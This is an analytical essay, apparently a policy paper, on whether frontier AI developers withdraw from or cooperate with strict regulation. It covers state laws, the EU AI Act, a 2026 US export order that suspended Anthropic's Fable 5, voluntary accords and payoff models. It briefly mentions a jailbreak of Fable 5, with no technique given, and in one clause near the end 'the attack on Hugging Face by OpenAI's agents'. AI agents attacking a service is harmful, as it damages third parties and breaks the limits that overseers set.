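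Abiri argues that the case for removing such rules rests on mistaken assumptions, including that regulation slows innovation substantially. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, which studies have generally found to have small effects on competitiveness. That supports the view that companies rarely leave over regulation, but it is weak evidence about a rule that could stop a company from releasing its main product.

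### Spending on the 2026 elections

Some industry leaders also tried to change who writes the laws. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports candidates who favour a single national standard with light regulation. It raised $125 million that year. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI said it was not funding the group. In November the group named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target because of the RAISE Act.

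Meta set up its own committees, including one in California, to support friendly candidates for state office, and by early 2026 it had committed about $65 million to them. Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The first two campaigns had about $190 million well before the vote, 190 times the highest fine for a single violation of SB 53. Meta had called that law a positive step in the same season that it began funding state campaigns. The money makes more sense as an attempt to prevent future laws than as a response to existing ones. It also shows that companies would rather resist by funding campaigns than by leaving the state. Leaving California would have cost a large developer far more than $65 million and given it little influence over the next bill.

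Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which probably made a federal override of state laws harder to pass. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the victory was partly attributed to concerns about AI and data centres in voter surveys. A federal law that overrides state laws without adding safety duties would now need the support of Democratic leaders in both chambers.

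### Binding laws or weakened laws

The table compares the main demands in the earlier and final versions of the three laws. The earlier versions of SB 53 include SB 1047.

| Demand | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Not a ban in Parliament's version, but the Commission can now order a model off the market | Dropped | Dropped |
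| Outside experts or auditors | Dropped from the Act, partly restored in the voluntary Code | Dropped | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Kept, "without undue delay" | Kept, within 15 days in most cases | Kept, within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | Raised from 2% to 3% of worldwide turnover | Cut from 30% of training cost to $1 million per violation | Cut from $30 million to $3 million |

The two American laws provide little evidence about which explanation is right. Lawmakers removed nearly everything above the second level of the strictness scale, and Anthropic described what was left of the California bill as existing practice. A company would have stayed in California whether it obeys any binding law or only laws it finds easy.

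Europe is a better test because the Commission kept its power to order a model off the market, refused the industry's request to delay the rules for general-purpose models, and began asking formal questions soon after its powers took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic answered and kept selling in Europe. This counts against the idea that developers stay only where regulators have given up their strongest powers. But the Commission hasn't yet used those powers against a frontier developer, and a company can tolerate for years a power it doesn't expect to be used. OpenAI had also already won the argument it cared about most, over whether its models were high-risk.

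Some of the cuts don't mark the limit of what developers would accept. Anthropic thought that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported the bill, so the leaders of at least two frontier developers were prepared to accept a much stricter law than SB 53. California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53 in September 2025, and a year later OpenAI, Google, Meta and others signed a White House accord that included outside auditors. The accord is milder than a legal duty because it is voluntary and its signatories choose their own auditors. The break-ins of summer 2026 had also made it more awkward for companies to refuse. Still, legislators would have been wrong to treat the companies' objections in 2025 as a fixed limit.

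The record also doesn't show that companies simply comply. The Midas Project's complaints, the questions about when OpenAI filed its report in Europe and the dispute over the subpoenas all involve a company that stayed in the market and is accused of falling short of the rules. OpenAI disputes the complaints under SB 53 and says it has been open with the attorney general. But if even some of the accusations are right, companies that didn't fully comply usually broke some of the rules and stayed, as the comparison of payoffs suggested. Regulators should then worry less about companies leaving than about whether they can detect violations.

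The best evidence on what happens without a negotiated compromise will probably come from the two cases still open. AI companies had no part in drafting California's nuisance and unfair competition laws, so lawmakers could not have adapted them to suit frontier developers. If a judge orders OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and the company complies and keeps operating in California, the argument that developers stay only under laws made acceptable to them will be much weaker. The Commission could provide a similar test by restricting a model in the EU. If the developer responded by withdrawing its other models too, that would be the first clear case of a frontier company leaving a major market over a safety demand.

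## Demands from the US federal government in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary. Ten days later the US Commerce Department imposed a restriction that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for customers everywhere. Anthropic obeyed, and by the end of the month it had promised the government more access to its models than before. California's lawsuit and the European Commission's new powers could have equally severe consequences for a developer, but neither has so far.

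### Testing agreements and the executive order

After CAISI's new testing agreements of May 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without one. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized fast innovation.

Officials then spent weeks arguing over how restrictive the next step should be and whether to make it mandatory. Trump planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The industry influenced this demand before the government issued it, as it had with the state laws.

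*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House order Trump signed on 2 June, covers models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count. Developers can ask whether a model counts and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will use it first. The government can get up to 30 days of access before those partners receive the model. The order sets no waiting period before a public release.

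The clause about mandatory licensing covers only one section of the order and does not take away the government's powers under other laws. The Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary system, and they finished it in early August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

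Smaller developers were unhappy, and Nolan reported critics' warning that Washington might be deciding in private who gets a head start. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the dispute had reached the courts. The Next Web argued that secret tests, secret thresholds and a 30-day preview together form a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge.

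Several developers accepted the framework, including Meta after a long delay over testing. But as long as the framework's terms are secret, their acceptance is poor evidence of how developers respond to strict demands.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

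Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government several times about the planned release and that officials had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The next morning, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. According to an Anthropic source, the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe.

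Sacks gave the administration's version, saying that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic had turned down a request to withdraw Fable 5. The Commerce Department's letter, a legal order, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, and Anthropic withdrew the model at about 10 p.m.

The order, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreign citizens on its own staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was complying but disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model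 used by hundreds of millions of people.

The letter was of a type that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. It cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
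- a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia

Neither ground fits the order easily. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's weights or code. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner. Lawfare, however, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, while Anthropic negotiated.

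The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including its own and OpenAI's, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government had overreacted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays a Washington Post report that officials were prepared to act well before Fable 5 came out.

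On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order's licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things, the order made the public only slightly safer.

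Anthropic went on sharing its models with the government. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, three days after the order, according to News Times (2026), and CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised more:

- expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the government's testers
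- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- a significant allocation of computing power for government testing and research
- help in developing a shared voluntary standard for the industry

Some of these promises continued existing work, and a company that wants to keep its product on sale has good reason to promise a lot. Even so, Anthropic's response was the opposite of what the withdrawal claim predicts. The government used the strictest kind of power on the scale, with little warning and on doubtful legal grounds, and Anthropic called the action unfair but then cooperated more.

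Anthropic's statement of 12 June supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and Amodei later developed this position into proposals for legislation. Anthropic wanted rules that apply to every developer, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to only one.

### OpenAI's limited launch

Less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

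OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems. CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the model launched publicly on 9 July.

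A White House official disputed that the government had approved the launch, saying "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was legally correct, since OpenAI could have released the model in June. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's model off the market, and an administration official had told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration.

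OpenAI probably had other reasons besides the threat. It was already discussing the release with officials before the order to Anthropic. It also gave up relatively little, because the restriction lasted 13 days and some customers could use the model throughout. Anthropic had also given the government advance notice, so notice alone did not protect a company.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies agreed to at a lunch with Trump on 29 September, is much less demanding. The one-page document describes four layers of control: safety controls inside the company, a check on whether they work, an outside auditor, and oversight by a committee of the board. It sets no penalties and originally set no timetable. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts this with the fines the same companies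 can face in the EU.

Meta, one of the companies the Trump AI accord covers, wrote much of it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before a lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and administration officials helped shape the text.

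Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch, but neither company signed. A general dislike of outside scrutiny is unlikely to be the reason, because both companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for more, and Microsoft had agreed to CAISI's tests in May.

The White House later added deadlines. On 3 December it announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The common minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors would audit against are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The companies promised to meet these deadlines but are not legally required to.

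The deadlines are a small example of a government asking for more after companies agree to something mild, and none of the six companies has publicly backed out. In 2023, Hubinger expected voluntary commitments to work this way. He also expected governments to turn them into law, which the accord does not do.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign.

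| Company | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |

Strictness can't explain which companies signed the accord and which signed the Paris Call. Neither text has legal force, and the Call's testing promise is vague enough for almost any company to keep. If each company had a fixed limit on how much it would accept, any company that signed the stricter text would also have signed the milder one. But Google and Meta signed the accord and not the Call, while Microsoft did the reverse, so at least one company signed the stricter text without signing the milder one, whichever text is stricter.

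Who was asking probably mattered more. Meta had largely written the accord, and both Meta and Google had been in dispute with European regulators for years. They might have seen little benefit in a European text that their home government had not joined. Political alignment explains Microsoft's choices less well. Declining President Trump's accord and signing President Macron's was unlikely to please Trump, but Microsoft sells to many European governments and may have wanted to reassure them.

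### How voluntary the cooperation is

Federal officials describe almost all of these arrangements as voluntary, but they have several ways to make refusal expensive.

Export controls are the government's most direct form of pressure. In July, a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order. His answer tied the voluntary review to a legal threat. One person familiar with the order to Anthropic called it "a de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would not dare cross the White House.

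The government is also a customer. The Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which can lead to a company losing defence business, and the label was still in force in June, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). The label arose from a different dispute over how the government could use Anthropic's models, but other developers could see that the administration was willing to use procurement against a company that had displeased it.

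Officials can also offer favours. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a federal programme that helps American companies sell AI systems abroad and gives the chosen companies faster reviews of their export licences. This benefit became more valuable once the government had shown that it could require a licence for access to a model.

These threats change the earlier comparison of payoffs, which assumed that a developer could stop sharing models with testers without risking its sales. In that example, the invented company stopped once sharing left it 1 million euros a year worse off than stopping. Its worldwide profit is 6,000 million euros a year. If its newest model earns a third of that, losing the model for 18 days would cost about 100 million euros. The company would then keep sharing if it thought stopping had even slightly more than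 a 1% chance of leading to such an order.

Coercion only partly explains why companies cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, long before anyone used export controls in this way, and Anthropic worked with officials for weeks on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Companies also refuse some requests, as when Microsoft and Amazon declined the accord and Anthropic kept Fable 5 on sale through hours of pressure. Companies appear free to decline a request when officials don't much care about the answer, as with the accord, but much less free when officials believe national security is at stake.

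### Governments with less leverage

Anthropic's response shows that a developer can increase its cooperation after facing a demand at the top of the scale, but this gives other governments only limited encouragement. Anthropic could not escape the order by leaving a market, because its headquarters, staff and contracts are in the United States and the order applied to its sales worldwide. Britain has no comparable power over an American company.

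Suppose a country accounts for 5% of the invented company's sales, and its government can block models only there. Losing the newest model in that country for 18 days would cost the company about 5 million euros. The company would keep sharing models with that government's testers only if it put the chance of a block above about 20%, compared with little more than 1% for the US government. A country of that size can still make an effective threat, but it needs the legal power to block models and a reputation for using it. Britain has neither. The EU's position is stronger because its market is much larger and the Commission can already restrict a model's access to it.

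Reynolds warned in December that a British law might lead to the country losing access to frontier models. British users had already lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days that June because of an American decision unrelated to British law. Britain could not have prevented that loss by asking only for what developers accept.

The order also showed that American export rules can restrict Britain's voluntary testing of AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The export rules count a foreign government body as a foreign person, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute use the model while the order was in force. A British law could require Anthropic to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but it could not make the Commerce Department grant that licence.

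## Why cooperation falls even when little is asked

Britain asks little of frontier developers, and its ministers expect this to preserve existing cooperation. They assume that strict demands drive developers away and that mild ones keep them cooperating. We can test the second assumption against developers' behaviour since 2023.

The withdrawal claim could be true without the second assumption, because strict demands could reduce cooperation even if it also faded under mild ones. But a policy of asking for little depends on that assumption, since the aim is to keep developers' present safety work by not pressing them. In the earlier example, this work was worth four times the gain from a stricter demand, so pressing for more made sense only if the chance of withdrawal was below one in five. If the work lost half its value over a few years while nobody demanded anything new, that limit would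 rise to one in three.

### The score for the 2023 commitments

Companies that made the 2023 White House commitments faced no penalty for breaking them and decided for themselves how to keep them. Wang and colleagues checked how well all 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the commitments' own words, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications contained enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

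| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the best three met only two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only 17% fits these scores, because the average cannot exceed 21% when five companies met at most two indicators each and the rest met none.

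Companies did better at things they had other reasons to do. All 16 published what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through the testing agreements that CAISI announced in August 2024.

Scores based on public evidence can understate or overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the others without publishing evidence and still score badly. Companies also have good reason to keep secret how they guard their model weights. Apple's low score partly reflects its joining a year after the first signatories. Other scores are too generous, since companies that make no images or audio earned full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio. xAI never made the commitments and has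 no score.

The study also covers only one point in time, and it doesn't show whether cooperation was rising or falling or what the companies would have done without the commitments. The largest developers documented between two-thirds and five-sixths of what they had promised, which could be used to defend modest requests. But the weakest results were on the commitment that may be most expensive to keep, and nobody had the authority to ask the eleven companies with no points whether they were keeping it.

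### Promises that companies loosened

Changes in the companies' own safety policies are better evidence of a decline. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI makes all these judgements itself, and a rival's release triggers the clause without any demand from a regulator.

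Anthropic made a larger change ten months later. Its first policy, from September 2023, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise survived several revisions, and the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

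Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, divides the old promise into two parts. The first lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its existing protections against biological weapons. The second lists more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

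An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay a model:

- If it has a clear lead over all its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
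- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is roughly level with a rival whose safeguards are weak, which is when competition puts the most pressure on a developer to continue.

In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left the company with weak evidence for persuading others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more powerful models. For example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting weights against the most capable attackers was not currently possible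 and would probably need government help. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. The company also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Laws were also getting stricter in this period, which complicates the comparison. Eight weeks before Anthropic's revision, California's SB 53 began requiring developers to follow their published frameworks, which gave them a reason to promise less. But Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, had endorsed the law, and complained that government was doing too little. OpenAI added its clause five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Neither company said a regulator had asked for too much.

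Anthropic also added commitments to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to let outside experts review some of these reports. It set public safety goals, though it calls them non-binding. According to its log of policy changes, it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Under the new policy, outsiders therefore learn more about the risks but have less assurance that Anthropic will pause.

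Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Anthropic changed its policy openly and explained why, but the people who had counted on the promise could do nothing about it. Regulators who rely on published promises face the same problem.

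### Why a promise costs more when rivals are free

Anthropic called its difficulty a "collective action problem", meaning that each company would gain if all were careful, but each gains by being less careful than the others. In an invented example, two identical developers each earn 1 billion euros a year, and both have promised to hold back new models until their safeguards are ready.

- Keeping the promise costs a company 100 million in delays.
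- If only one company keeps it, customers worth 200 million a year move to the rival, which has newer models.
- Each company that drops the promise makes a serious accident more likely. An accident would turn the public against the whole industry, so the expected cost is 150 million for both companies.

| Profit in € million | B keeps its promise | B drops its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | A 900, B 900 | A 550, B 1,050 |
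| A drops its promise | A 1,050, B 550 | A 700, B 700 |

If B keeps its promise, A's promise costs A only the 100 million in delays. If B drops its promise, A also loses 200 million in sales, so its own promise costs it 300 million. Whatever the other does, each company earns 150 million more by dropping its promise. Both therefore drop their promises even though no government has asked them for anything, and they earn 700 million each instead of the 900 million each they could have earned by keeping them.

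If a law requires both companies to wait, and breaking it carries an expected fine of more than 150 million, both do best by waiting, and each earns 200 million more than it would without the law. The earlier model of one firm facing a law left out this benefit because it included only the firm's compliance costs. The law costs each company 100 million in delays, while keeping a voluntary promise to wait can cost 300 million. A developer might therefore refuse to do something alone but accept a law that makes everyone do it.

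If a company that breaks the law has only a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed 1,500 million, one and a half times its annual profit, to deter it. The law must also cover companies that would otherwise take the regulated companies' customers. If a third developer, in a country without such a law, won 250 million of business from each company that waits, the two regulated companies would each earn 650 million under the law and 700 million without it, so both would oppose it.

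Real companies also interact repeatedly, so they can make their own caution depend on their rivals' behaviour, as Anthropic does in its appendix. Such a policy requires good information about rivals, which Anthropic warns it will often lack. It can also spread carelessness, because one careless developer is enough to release the others from their commitments.

Caution can bring a company benefits that are not in the table. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which careful companies attract talented staff and competitors copy them to avoid losing recruits. If keeping its promise alone earned a company more than 150 million in this way, it would keep the promise whatever its rival did.

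Anthropic has shown some restraint. It postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend), and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei said the company could delay further if it was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares reportedly jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

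A single day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. But the delay shows that a company can hold back a model even when no law or binding promise requires it. The benefits of a good reputation are probably more likely to make up for the cost of cheap precautions than expensive ones. Anthropic wrote that it had put its 2025 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but might be unable to do the same for more powerful models.

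### A model in which weak rules lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a tool for hospitals. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides whether to make the final product safer.

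In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. A company that adds twice as much safety therefore pays four times as much. Putting simple numbers into the formulas, with revenue equal to the final safety level and shared equally, gives these results:

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
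|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.4 makes the final product less safe, even though the product reaches 0.5 without any rule. The developer can spend nothing on safety, knowing that the law will make the specialist bring the product up to 0.4. The developer's revenue falls slightly, but its costs disappear, so its profit rises a little. The specialist does all the safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some floor on the specialist alone has this effect however the companies share the revenue, as long as each gets a part of it. In this example, floors below 0.375 have no effect.

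With floors on both companies, safety doubles and each company earns more than it did without any rule. They could not have reached this outcome by agreement. If the developer raised its contribution to 0.5 and trusted the specialist to add another 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. The developer's profit would then fall to 0.125, less than it earned without a rule. The developer foresees this and doesn't raise its contribution. Laufer and colleagues describe the rule as a commitment device because it guarantees each company that the other will do its part. They suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

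If the regulator in this example keeps raising both floors, with the developer's at half the specialist's, the companies' profits fall back to the unregulated level when final safety reaches 1.5, three times the original. Their profits reach zero at 2, and they would abandon the product if the floors rose any higher. In this model, the claim that companies would withdraw is therefore true for extreme demands but false for a wide range of strict ones. The width of that range depends on customers paying more for safer products, which is a doubtful assumption when the dangers fall on other people, as with biological weapons.

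The model has no competing developers, so it doesn't cover a race between companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It also assumes that companies always obey the floors, though a real developer might do better by breaking the law. Either player in the model can abstain, but then both earn nothing. A real developer can leave one country and keep selling in others. If it had too little computing power to serve every market, it might leave a country where it could still make a profit under the rules, because it could earn more elsewhere. Since the model omits this option, a government can't use it to work out how high a floor can go before a developer leaves.

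The result on weak rules is still relevant to Britain, whose rules on the use of AI resemble a minimum standard for the specialist alone. This doesn't prove that British law has made models less safe, since nobody has measured whether it falls in the range where weak rules backfire, and developers sell the same models in many countries. But the result suggests that rules for users alone could do harm, rather than merely fail to help.

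### Developers and employees who asked for rules

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They described the same competitive problem, writing that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

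More than 1,200 people signed the open letter, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Among them were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed, according to a count relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. These percentages include staff who have nothing to do with building models, and Mowshowitz thought that a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed. He also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

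The statement is evidence that many insiders think their own companies cannot slow down alone. It is weaker evidence that they would accept any particular law, because they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI's growing ability to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had convinced him that developers must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps:

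1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other developers. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

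Other leaders soon joined the call, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. They included Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). With Amodei, they represent four of the five frontier developers, all but Meta. Altman's support seems to conflict with the money that OpenAI's president has given to a campaign for light regulation, although someone could consistently favour both a slowdown and a single national standard.

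On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation based on the idea. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the main demands. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait for a period before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

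Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This is at the top of the strictness scale and covers even models that never reach a customer. His reasoning matches the payoff table. According to Stanton, he argued that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that stopped cooperating could endanger everyone.

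A company can safely support a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass, so these proposals are weaker evidence than Anthropic's conduct after the June order on Fable 5. Anthropic also has its own reasons for wanting a law. Amodei asked for a well-defined process that would prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, and Anthropic had recently lost 18 days of sales to an order that the government issued without such a process. A statute might make the government's actions more predictable. Still, a company that wanted to escape strict demands would be unlikely to ask Congress to create the power to stop its training runs.

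Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. The first reason is the problem of the third developer that no law covers. To address it, he proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection of model weights. If these measures worked, foreign developers would gain less whenever American ones slowed down. His proposals therefore don't show how Anthropic would respond to a law that required a long halt in the United States alone.

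### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, who had defended the administration's order on Fable 5, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often because those companies helped write them.

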